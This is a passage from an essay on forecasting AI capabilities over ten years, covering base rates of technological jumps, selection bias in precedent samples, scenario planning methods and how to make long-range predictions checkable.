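The guess of a third may be too low. AI Impacts found that 14 of 39 large jumps were robust, which is about a third, but a technology with several large jumps needs only one of them to be robust. Of the 15 trends with a large jump, 12 had at least one that was robust. Applying that proportion to Sempere's twelve technologies would give 19% instead of 8%, although a jump he considered big may not have amounted to a hundred years of progress.

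A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the two studies measured different things. The team started with suggestions, dropped those that looked unpromising after brief research, and gathered data on the rest. Its 32% was a share of the candidates that remained, whereas Sempere estimated something closer to the share of all technologies that would become strong candidates. The team had already investigated eight of his fifty technologies. He had rated seven of the eight as plausibly big jumps, and the team had found large, robust jumps in three of those seven. Using that 43% rate would raise his 8% to about 10%.

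The same reply gave a reason to think that even 8% was too high. A category such as robotics contains many technologies, so a jump somewhere in robotics is much more likely than a jump in any one of them. Sempere responded by sorting his list into 21 broad categories and 29 narrow ones, and found big jumps in 24% of each group. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because just five broad categories and seven narrow ones had big jumps.

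Sempere's judgements are easier to criticise than his sampling. His database records a big jump in aviation with the Wright brothers, on the grounds that they were "more analytical and capable than any before them", but it doesn't measure progress or give the size of the jump in years. AI Impacts did measure aviation, and the result depends on the measure. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain a single jump, equal to 19 years of progress, in 1956. The speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped by more than a century of progress in 1919, when an aeroplane first made the trip without stopping. Grace calculates that even if the Wrights' first aeroplane had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

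Sempere suspected that his own interest in discontinuities had made him see too many of them. He also thought that Wikipedia's editors might favour technologies that are well known or important in English-speaking countries. The list includes perpetual motion machines, which have no progress to measure. But his approach let him count jumps for which no good figures survive. The price of books fell sharply after the invention of the printing press, and he thought it absurd that AI Impacts did not count this as a large, robust jump. Its researchers had too short a record to be sure, and an earlier fall of similar size, apparently from the switch from parchment to paper, made the later fall less unusual.

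### How far selection could explain the gap

Suppose that 8% of technologies have a large, robust jump at some point, or 80 out of 1,000. People remember sudden changes more easily than gradual ones, so suppose that when asked for examples, they suggest 27% of the technologies that jumped and 5% of the 920 that didn't. Their list contains about 22 that jumped and 46 that didn't. The share that jumped is therefore 32% on the list, compared with 8% of all technologies, because people were 5.4 times as likely to suggest a technology that jumped.

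The general rule uses odds, meaning the share of cases with a jump divided by the share without one. If people are k times as likely to suggest a technology that jumped, then

odds in the sample = k × odds among all technologies.

The table works backwards from a sample in which 32% jumped.

| How many times as likely people are to suggest a technology that jumped | Share of all technologies that jumped |
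|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5.4 | 8% |
| 10 | 4.5% |

This illustrates how selection works, but nobody has measured k, and the 5.4 is not an estimate of the bias in AI Impacts' sample. AI Impacts counted measured trends and Sempere counted whole technologies, so their percentages would probably differ even without any bias.

Grace offers some evidence that this bias may be fairly small. She first thought jumps were rare, because many of the suggested ones turned out to be gradual progress. Her team later found many jumps where it had not been looking for them, and she concluded that its deliberate search had not been very effective. If people are bad at recognising jumps, a sample built from their suggestions is less skewed than its makers feared.

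Chance could also explain part of the gap. If the 38 trends were independent, finding jumps in 12 of them would give a 95% interval for the true share of about 19% to 47%, which includes Sempere's 24%. The trends overlap, so the real interval is wider. If AI Impacts had gathered 380 trends in the same way, its estimate would have been more precise but would have had the same selection bias.

### The chance of a jump within ten years

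A technology that jumps at some point in its history is unlikely to do so in any particular decade. Leaving out printing, whose jump came in 1450, Sempere found that the other eleven technologies with a big jump had waited 88 years on average. He counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology, whichever came later. An average wait of 88 years suggests a chance of roughly 1% a year. He rounded the share that ever has a large, robust jump up to 10%, so the chance for a typical technology over ten years is

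0.10 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

For AI he raised the share to 30% and the yearly rate to 2%:

0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5%.

The increase from 1% to 5.5% comes entirely from his adjustment, which he admitted was not principled. He based it on his experience as a forecaster, and one possible reason he gave was that GPT-3, released in 2020, might already have been a jump. Others replied that GPT-3 had continued an existing trend.

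AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust jumps per trend per year, which gives about a 1% chance of one over ten years. But this average includes trends that go back thousands of years with very few records. The group also calculated that 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps. If AI sets ten records a year on some measure, it will add a hundred data points in ten years. At 1.4% each, the chance of at least one large, robust jump is 76%. A forecaster can therefore get 1% or 76% from the same 38 trends, depending on which rate they use. The rate per year seems more sensible here, because records that come every few weeks leave little time for progress to build up between them.

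Neither figure is a good guide to how abrupt AI progress will feel. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, so a faster trend requires a bigger jump to count as a discontinuity. Task length has recently grown about tenfold a year. If a new model raised it a thousandfold overnight, that would equal only three years of progress, and AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity. A large one would require multiplying task length by 10^100. So someone who accepts the 1% can still expect AI to change suddenly enough to surprise nearly everyone.

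The rate of progress after a jump may also matter more to a ten-year forecast than the jump itself. Grace noticed that the rate of progress had changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor discoveries of the late 1980s, for example, the highest known temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, and it comes from the same skewed sample. If it holds more widely, a forecaster who sees AI jump should expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old rate.

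By AI Impacts' definition, AI may already have caused a moderate jump in mathematics, depending on the past rate used for comparison. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top hundred as resolved within six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. At the average rate for that period, this amounts to more than thirty years of progress. At the rate of the best earlier year, when mathematicians resolved four, it amounts to eight years, which is too few to count as a moderate jump.

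A forecaster in December 2026 would think of mathematics first, because AI has just transformed it. *Q* (2026), a research note from August on how much AI has sped up discovery, covers more fields. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen steeply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 in the first seven months of 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up, though the note came out before the autumn's results. Seven measures of algorithmic progress, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model, showed no clear change. A forecaster who took any one of these fields as the precedent for AI's effect on science would miss how much they differ.

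### Famous failed forecasts

Convenient precedents also appear in arguments about whether to trust experts. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and Yudkowsky's essay on why there will be no clear warning before AGI use the same few stories. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine", and the next morning Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and within four years he was in charge of the first one. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that nobody would fly for fifty years.

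Michael Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, argues that these stories of failed forecasts are weaker evidence than they seem. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard, which helped cause the discovery that refuted it. When asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said 10%, so the event's happening doesn't show that his forecast was bad. The evidence for Wright's forecast is a 1908 speech in which he recalled something he had once said in private.

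Aird's more general objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky probably looked for failed forecasts, or already knew of some because others had looked for them. Experts have made so many forecasts that anyone who searches will find four bad ones, whether experts are usually right or usually wrong, so the four stories hardly help to decide which is true. Four failures in a random sample would be much stronger evidence. If experts are wrong 1% of the time, the chance that four randomly chosen forecasts are all wrong is one in a hundred million. If they are wrong 99% of the time, it is 96%.

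Several people defended the stories. One pointed out that a forecast which provokes its own refutation makes technology look less predictable, and Aird accepted this as a fair point. Another replied that Fermi's private estimate of 10% was little help to people who heard only the word "remote" and took it to mean a much lower probability. Both replies seem right to me about the individual cases, but neither addresses the problem of how the cases were selected.

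Another defence was that small samples can be very informative. Someone who has no idea how much a gram is will learn a lot from weighing a single sweet, since it rules out most possible answers. Aird agreed, but thought it mattered more whether the sample was typical. We can estimate roughly what sweets weigh from one sweet only if nobody picked it for being the heaviest in the bag.

Kokotajlo made the best case for hand-picked examples. Suppose history contains only about a hundred technologies as important as the atomic bomb and the aeroplane. If both took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies did so. Hand-picking does no harm here, because any cases the forecaster forgot could only raise the figure. But the argument gives only a minimum, and it requires an independent way to decide which technologies belong among the hundred. Hand-picked failures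 are also enough to disprove the claim that a technology must be far off because an eminent scientist says so, which was much of what Ord and Yudkowsky wanted to show.

### The technologies behind the error bands

The hindcasts behind the error bands also use a convenience sample, since Farmer and Lafond mostly took whatever series were available. The chemical series stop around 1970 because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware.

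A long series also produces more test forecasts than a short one. Based on the lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, the price of milk in the United States, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, about a fifth. Milk, magnesium, aluminium, transistors, memory chips and solar modules together account for more than half. A few long records therefore strongly influence the measured rate at which forecast errors grow across the "53 technologies".

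In a second stage of selection, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, maize, and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity had risen by more than 10% a year on average. Dropping these technologies made sense for a paper about technologies that improve, but the test used each technology's whole record, including years that a forecaster in the past could not have seen. The hindcasts therefore show how well the method works for technologies that turned out to keep improving. AI would easily pass the same test today, but nobody knows whether the measures that forecasters now extrapolate will still pass it in 2036.

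They did check whether the choice of technologies mattered. In 10,000 trials they removed about half of the 53 at random, and the errors kept growing with the horizon in the same way. Milk was missing from roughly half of the trials, so the result did not depend on milk alone. But about three-quarters of the 53 technologies were chemicals and metals, so the smaller samples were, on average, just as skewed.

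### Remedies and what they cost

Much of this trouble arises when people choose cases after they know how they turned out. The most thorough remedy is to fix the sampling frame, the full list from which the cases will come, before looking at any outcomes. Singh, Triulzi and Magee built such a frame in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) by dividing the US patent system into 1,757 kinds of technology, which together contain 97% of all patents. Technologies with directly measured rates of improvement cover less than 15% of patents.

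Their list of technologies is nearly complete, but to cover so many, they had to estimate rates of improvement instead of measuring them directly. They based each estimate on how central a technology's patents are in the network of patents that cite one another. Earlier researchers had tested this method on 30 technologies with good records, so the estimates for all 1,757 depend on those 30 being typical. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 229% a year for one kind of network software. The fastest-improving technologies are mostly software, for which people have rarely kept long records of performance. A forecaster who uses only technologies with measured records therefore leaves out many of those most like AI.

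Borrowing a list that someone made for another purpose, as Sempere did with Wikipedia's, takes much less work than compiling a new one. For mathematics, *Q* uses lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up for their own reasons, including David Hilbert's from 1900, Stephen Smale's from 1998 and Ben Green's list of a hundred. By August 2026, AI had helped to settle three of the entries, one of them only in part. Borrowed lists tend to be short, which makes any change in the rate hard to detect. Before 2026, mathematicians solved just under two of Green's problems a year, so one or two extra in half a year are weak evidence of a change. The lists also overlap. The Riemann hypothesis is on Hilbert's list, on Smale's and among the Millennium Prize Problems, so adding the lists together would count the November proof three times.

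Once a forecaster has a frame, they can draw cases from it at random, so their preferences don't affect which cases are chosen. Grace lists a more random sample of trends among the questions she would like someone to answer. Such a sample would take a lot of work. Estimating a share of around 8% to within four percentage points would require about 180 technologies, nearly five times as many as the trends AI Impacts studied over several years. Many of them would have no usable figures, and dropping those would turn the random sample back into a convenience sample. The lack of figures is one reason AI Impacts did not sample this way.

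Anyone who knows how many cases were tried or considered can easily report that number, the denominator. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had solved ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. In October OpenAI disclosed the number of problems tried for a much larger set. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 major open problems, or 9%, against a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried, an extraordinary result for problems that had defeated mathematicians. A forecaster needs that 6% figure to judge how likely the same model would have been to solve another problem of that kind, and could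 not calculate it from the 372 results alone.

Where a case has no measurements, several people can rate it independently. Sempere suggested this to dilute his own leaning towards jumps. It would probably help, judging by a small overlap with AI Impacts, which confirmed only three of the seven big jumps on his list that it had also investigated. But each extra rater has to read about all fifty technologies, and averaging the ratings doesn't correct errors that the raters share. Shared errors are a risk if the raters all come from one web forum where people are fascinated by discontinuities.

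The simplest check is to rerun the forecast without each precedent in turn. Sempere's estimate of 1% a year holds up well, since removing any one of the eleven technologies leaves the average wait between 81 and 96 years. The 32% from AI Impacts depends more on individual cases. Without the pyramid of Djoser, only nine of the 38 trends have a large, robust jump, or 24%. If the steamship Great Eastern is also excluded, on the grounds that ships were growing along a hyperbola, seven trends remain, or 18%. The pyramid and the ship together account for over two-fifths of the 32%. This check can show that a forecast depends too much on one case, but it can't add the technologies that improved so steadily that nobody thought to suggest them.

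## How many scenarios should a forecast contain?

Four or five scenarios are usually enough for a forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2036. A forecaster who writes one for every combination of uncertainties will soon have hundreds. Each scenario can follow a different precedent. For example, the length of tasks AI can complete might keep growing as it has since 2024, grow more slowly when money or chips run short, or grow faster as AI takes over more of its own development.

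### How the number grows

Suppose a forecaster lists five yes-or-no uncertainties, such as whether spending on AI keeps rising and whether governments restrict large training runs. Each one doubles the number of combinations, so there are 2⁵, or 32. Six uncertainties that can each be low, medium or high give 3⁶, or 729, combinations.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that argues for scenario planning in AI governance, gives examples of how quickly the number of scenarios grows as uncertainties are added. Three possible dates for AGI and three levels of difficulty in making AI safe give nine scenarios, which a planner can think through one at a time. Hua and Belfield's study of how well European competition law would work as AI develops had five uncertainties, four with three possible values and one with six, which give 486 combinations. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertainties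 about advanced AI, which give 15,116,544 combinations, and an analyst would need about 126 working years to spend one minute on each.

Hua and Belfield avoided the problem by looking at most of their uncertainties separately. This takes much less work but misses how the uncertainties affect one another. A planner might generally prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but prefer the earlier date if making AI safe turns out to be easy. Uncertainties also interact in forecasts of what AI will be able to do. For example, an end to the growth in spending would slow AI much more if most algorithmic progress depends on that growth.

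### Lists that cover everything

A list of all 32 combinations includes whatever happens, so if the forecaster gives no probabilities, no event could show that the list was wrong. A short list can have the same fault. "AI will improve faster than the trend, slower than the trend, or at about the same rate" has only three scenarios but also covers every possible future.

A list of scenarios without probabilities can be wrong only if it leaves out what actually happens. Adding probabilities turns the list into a forecast. Someone who gives "slower" an 80% chance makes a stronger forecast than someone who gives each of the three scenarios a one-in-three chance, but that forecast could turn out badly.

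### Stories with too many details

The opposite danger is a scenario so specific that it is probably false. If a scenario has ten independent details and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty such details, it is about 12%.

A story can't be more likely than its least likely detail, but its exact probability depends on how the details are related, and in real stories they are seldom independent. Suppose a story has ten details, each 90% likely. The chance that all ten are right is 90% if one cause makes them come true or fail together, and zero if exactly one, which could be any of them, always fails.

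People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a general one that includes it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked a group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the story easier to believe.

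A story made entirely of likely steps can also reach its end far too early. Suppose a story has five steps, and each takes one year with a probability of 50%, two years with 30% and four years with 20%. A writer who always picks the most likely length will finish the story in five years, but the chance that every step takes one year is only 3%. The median total is nine years, which is also the most likely total.

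### Which uncertainties matter

The easiest way to shorten a list of scenarios is to drop the uncertainties that hardly affect the answer. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 70% chance of being able to do a researcher's whole job by the end of 2036, and a 50% chance of designing useful evaluations of other AI systems by 2029. If reaching the 2029 milestone would raise the 70% to 90%, missing it must lower the 70% to 50%, because the two outcomes are equally likely and their forecasts must average 70%. Either way the forecast moves by 20 points, so this uncertainty is worth keeping.

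A more dramatic event may matter less. If a worldwide ban on AI research would reduce the 70% to zero but has only a 1% chance of happening, learning whether it happens will move the forecast by 1.4 points on average. The ban could still deserve a scenario in a policy exercise, but the forecaster can leave it out without much loss.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues built an interview method on this idea at the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 21 experts on AI and its risks, and three superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate forecasts), for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Each person then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. Most interviews followed a single path towards disaster, with one warning sign at each of three dates.

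A conditional tree is a diagram in which each event is a node and each link shows how much that event raises or lowers the probability of what follows. The tree stays small if it follows only one path. Three yes-or-no events have eight combinations, but there are four endings if the forecaster asks about the second event only when the first has happened, and about the third only when the second has. Ten events would give eleven endings instead of 1,024.

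McCaslin and colleagues turned the interviews into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much each answer would change their minds. The researchers scored each question by the share of the uncertainty about extinction that its answer was expected to remove. They compared 13 of the questions with ten AI questions that had drawn many forecasters on two popular websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with an answer due by 2030, the ones from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. For questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, though that difference could be due to chance.

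This comparison was easy to win, because forecasting websites don't choose their questions for this purpose. The best question, about whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response, would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty, compared with about 0.3% for the best of the popular questions. These figures also depend on eight people's predictions of how they would change their minds, some made in a minute or less. Nobody can check those predictions before 2030.

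The best questions may also depend on who answers them. Superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm from AI, while the experts put more weight on what AI could do and whether developers could make it share their goals. Of the 21 experts, 13 had put the risk of extinction above 10%, so they were not a neutral group. It would make sense to interview people who disagree about the speed of progress when forecasting what AI can do in 2036.

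McCaslin and colleagues say the full process takes too much work for most subjects and suggest writing only one or two questions per interview. A forecaster working alone could get some of the benefit by writing down ten possible events, estimating how far each would move the forecast on average, and keeping the best three.

### Removing impossible combinations

Some of the remaining combinations contradict themselves, and morphological analysis is a systematic way to find them. The analyst lists the possible values of each uncertainty, then checks the values two at a time for contradictions. Nine yes-or-no uncertainties have 512 combinations but only 36 pairs. Each pair has four combinations of values, so 144 checks cover every pair. Each contradiction rules out up to a quarter of the 512 combinations.

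The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used this method to write AI scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff started with 25 uncertainties and kept nine that could change major decisions and were as independent of one another as possible. They left out job losses, for instance, because those depend largely on how well AI can work on its own. The nine include whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether anyone can download a very powerful model, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, agree to restrict AI development.

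CFG describes four rules for discarding contradictory combinations, which together reduce the 512 to 210. The staff then discussed which differences mattered and sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups. This second step relied on judgement and reduced the number about twentyfold, while the rules cut it by more than half.

Judgement also affected the rules. One rule assumes that, without an international agreement, no developer can be at least a year ahead of all others while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. By CFG's definitions, both conditions would hold if a Chinese developer had the one-year lead. The rule therefore excludes a possible future, however unlikely it seemed in 2024.

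Another rule removed futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG did this "not because it is unlikely", but because cases of misuse are more useful to policymakers. That is reasonable for planning, but anyone who treated the published scenarios as a sample of likely futures would greatly overestimate the danger of such models, just as someone relying on a list of famous inventions would overestimate how often technology jumps.

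To narrow the possibilities, Kilian and colleagues asked experts for forecasts on each of their 14 uncertainties and used a computer to find four scenarios that best captured clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the forecasts. That is awkward for Convergence Analysis's own case for scenario planning, which begins with the complaint that AI experts are unreliable forecasters.

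### Merging what is left

A forecast of AI's abilities can contain far fewer scenarios than a forecast for policy, because many differences that matter to governments don't change what AI can do. Only two of CFG's nine uncertainties are directly about AI's ability to do people's work: whether agents can carry out ordinary office tasks, and whether AI can greatly speed up AI research. Whether a model is free to download matters a great deal to a government worried about terrorism but has little effect on which tasks the best model can do. A forecaster can merge two scenarios that differ only in this way and add their probabilities.

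The table shows how this might work for the question about a researcher's job. The numbers are only an illustration.

| What happens between 2026 and 2036 | Probability | Chance that AI can do the job by the end of 2036 | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps speeding up its own development | 35% | 98% | 34.3% |
| Progress continues at about its present pace | 30% | 80% | 24% |
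| Money, chips, power or data run short | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Governments deliberately slow development | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Anything else | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 70.3% |

The forecaster multiplies the two percentages in each row and adds the results. Because the scenarios' probabilities sum to one, ruling out one scenario makes the others more likely. If governments firmly rejected a slowdown, the forecaster would remove that row, divide the remaining total by 0.9 and get 76%.

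Splitting a row into several scenarios is worthwhile only if the parts lead to different answers, or if some observation before 2036 would affect them differently. For example, splitting the shortage in the third row into separate scenarios for money, chips, power and data would not change the total if AI had a 40% chance of success in each. By this test, most of the 32 or 729 combinations are not worth a separate scenario.

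The last row is a catch-all for futures the forecaster has not imagined. Without it, the probabilities of the named scenarios have to add up to 100%, so at least one of them is too high. Cotra and Davidson each kept 10% in reserve for a similar reason. Nobody can say much about what AI could do in an unimagined future, but with a catch-all of 5%, even the most extreme guess changes the total by only a few points.

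### One story with dates

Kokotajlo has twice written a single detailed story instead. He published "What 2026 looks like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. For each year, he made his best guess at what would follow from the year before. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that such a story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims, but still useful.

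*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) picks out 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 completely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. The share that were completely right fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to five out of ten for 2023 and seven out of sixteen for 2024. Taken as a single claim, the story was therefore false by the end of 2022, but its details were remarkably good for their time. Technical predictions seemed more accurate than those about society, and Kokotajlo had been, if anything, too cautious about what AI could do.

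One person did this scoring in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and decided which sentences counted as predictions, including "the hype is building". There is also a selection problem. People went back to Kokotajlo's essay because it had done well, and nobody has counted how many similar stories from 2021 are forgotten because they did badly.

The rest of the story was partly right. Kokotajlo expected developers to lose interest in making models bigger and to have them work longer before answering, in groups he called bureaucracies, which resemble today's teams of AI agents. He also correctly expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026. But he overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories, and he wrongly predicted a flood of AI propaganda that would drive political groups onto separate versions of the internet.

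Kokotajlo was also right about when capable agents would appear but wrong about how developers would make them. He expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but they mainly used problems in coding, mathematics and web research. This mistake would not have mattered in a list of merged scenarios, because both training methods lead to agents by 2025.

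In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a more ambitious subject. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. In the published version, AI agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. The story then has two endings, one in which development races ahead and one in which it slows down.

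*AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy, and its writers said 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, though their medians were later. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the work began, but his median had moved later by the time they published. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning events had about a four-in-five chance of moving more slowly. That makes the gap Naam found between the story's task lengths and real research work less surprising, though the story could still be wrong.

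*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) scores the story by its pace, where 100% means that events are on schedule and 50% means that they are moving half as fast. It put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026. In *AI 2027*, the great acceleration runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029.

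The score averages predictions that varied widely in accuracy. The AI Futures Project expected the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best result was only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The score also depends on the method of averaging. Counting all 15 numerical predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, so the project preferred to average by category.

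A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from indicators such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. The AI Futures Project itself estimated that the speed-up AI gave to software research was only 17% of what the story predicted, mainly because the writers had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. A member of the project replied that the leading companies' revenue had since risen above the prediction.

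Lifland and colleagues estimated that the overall pace had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. They counted the passage on China in mid-2026 as a miss because they saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. The story was more accurate about how far Chinese models would trail the best American ones, predicting a gap of about six months, compared with about four on Epoch's capability index. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's own contribution to the speed of AI progress was five months ahead of the story, if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right. Nine months earlier, the story had looked worst on a similar measure.

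Scoring a story by its pace can make a wrong story look right but late. The AI Futures Project's method includes asking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it gives no rule for deciding when they have. A writer could solve this by listing, before publication, a few events that would count against the whole story regardless of pace.

The strongest reason to write such a story is that its author learns from it. Kokotajlo told Collier that a possibility may look absurd until someone works through the steps and finds that each one makes sense. At other times the writer can't make the plot coherent. Writing the 2021 story also led him to ask how chatbots would talk about their own feelings, before he had seen anyone else raise the question. The story doesn't have to come true to be useful in these ways, so a forecaster could write one privately, use it to find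 the important uncertainties, and publish only the probabilities.

### Planning without probabilities

CFG considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously and discuss the decisions that might lead to it. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that governments should prepare for AGI just as military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

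The main benefit of including several scenarios is that people who disagree about the future can still test the same plan. Suppose a government intends to review its AI rules every five years. That might be adequate if progress stalls but would be far too slow if AI research doubled its speed every year. Officials who give the fast scenario a 5% chance and officials who give it 60% can agree to add an earlier review if AI passes a set threshold.

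Other choices are harder because the better option may depend on which scenario comes true. Money spent on retraining workers, for example, can't also fund research into controlling AI. Convergence Analysis accepts that when a strategy works in some scenarios but not in others, planners have to decide which scenarios are more likely. To do that they need probabilities, and these have to be written down if anyone is to check later how good they were.

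Readers may also infer probabilities that the writers never intended. They may well assume that each of ten unweighted scenarios has a 10% chance. After experts commented on its drafts, CFG gave its arms-race scenario two endings, because rivalry between the United States and China might lead to a long standoff instead of open conflict. A reader who weighs all endings equally would now think an arms race twice as likely as before, although CFG made no such claim.

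Agreement between published scenarios is also not strong evidence that they are right. CFG's 20 outside experts included Kokotajlo, Lifland and people from Convergence Analysis, so all three approaches come partly from the same small group of people.

Observers can still check some parts of an unweighted set of scenarios. In CFG's scenarios, the computation used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest and 3.5-fold in the fastest. Crox measured growth of 3.6-fold a year for 2020 to 2025, which was already slightly above that range. Observers can therefore tell which scenario events most resemble, but not whether CFG forecast well, because it never said which scenario it expected.

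Forecasters can combine the two approaches. The forecasting website Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, began a workshop with four possible states of the world in 2030. Subject experts and professional forecasters then added probabilistic forecasts to find which policies would most reduce the risk. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies or levels of investment, because an official can't work out what to do from a probability of 20% alone.

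They also suggest choosing in advance which observations should make planners reconsider. One of their examples is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, which would undermine the assumptions behind slower scenarios. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months from the working week it reached in November 2026, it will pass three weeks by the middle of 2027, at least at METR's 50% success rate. Planners who had attached that condition to a slow scenario would then have to revise or drop the scenario, even if they had never given it a probability.

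## What makes a ten-year prediction checkable?

People can score a probability forecast for 2036 only if they agree, when the time comes, on whether the event happened. To settle this, forecasters can write a resolution criterion in advance, which is a rule for deciding whether the prediction came true. Most past long-range forecasts had no such rule.

In 2019 Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. He read the existing studies, commissioned a new one, and concluded that he could learn little from any of them, for seven reasons. Forecasters often wrote too vaguely for anyone to judge their forecasts. Even when a forecast was precise, the facts needed to check it could be hard to find. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Most forecasts had no simple baseline to compare them with, so nobody could tell how hard they had been to get right.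 Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Few studies could show why some forecasts did better than others. And the old forecasting exercises may have been too unlike the forecasts that Open Philanthropy, his employer at the time, makes about its own grants.

Two forecasts from Muehlhauser's collection show how wording affects whether a prediction can be checked. One, made in 1972, was that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would be 380 parts per million in 2000. The true figure was about 370, so we can tell that the forecast was slightly too high without asking its author what it meant. The other, made in 1964, was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that only did well on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's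 Deep Blue beat the world champion, but it was false if the machine had to hold a conversation.

Both forecasts name a year, so a date alone doesn't make a prediction checkable. Even a precisely worded prediction can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

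Forecasters can deal with vagueness, missing sources, unstated confidence and missing baselines when they write the prediction. Incentives are harder to fix, because someone has to come back later and check the prediction. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies had ever gone back to check.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Brooks made this prediction about robot hands for the decade to January 2036: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He has since added that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so it seems that only a robot as deft as a person would clearly prove him wrong.

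To make the claim checkable, a forecaster first needs a measure, such as a list of a hundred everyday tasks for the hands. These could include buttoning a shirt, finding one key in a pocket or peeling a sticker off an apple. The forecaster times some adults on each task and publishes the median times. On the day of the test, a laboratory draws twenty of the tasks at random, so that a company can't build a robot that does only those twenty. No person may control the robot remotely. This condition matters because *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that companies use remote control whenever they demonstrate the hands of humanoid robots in person.

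The prediction then needs a threshold, such as completing 15 of the 20 tasks, each in no more than three times the median adult's time. Another forecaster could reasonably choose 10 or 19 tasks, which would change the probability but not whether anyone can check the prediction. A careful forecaster could give separate probabilities for 5, 10, 15 and 20 tasks.

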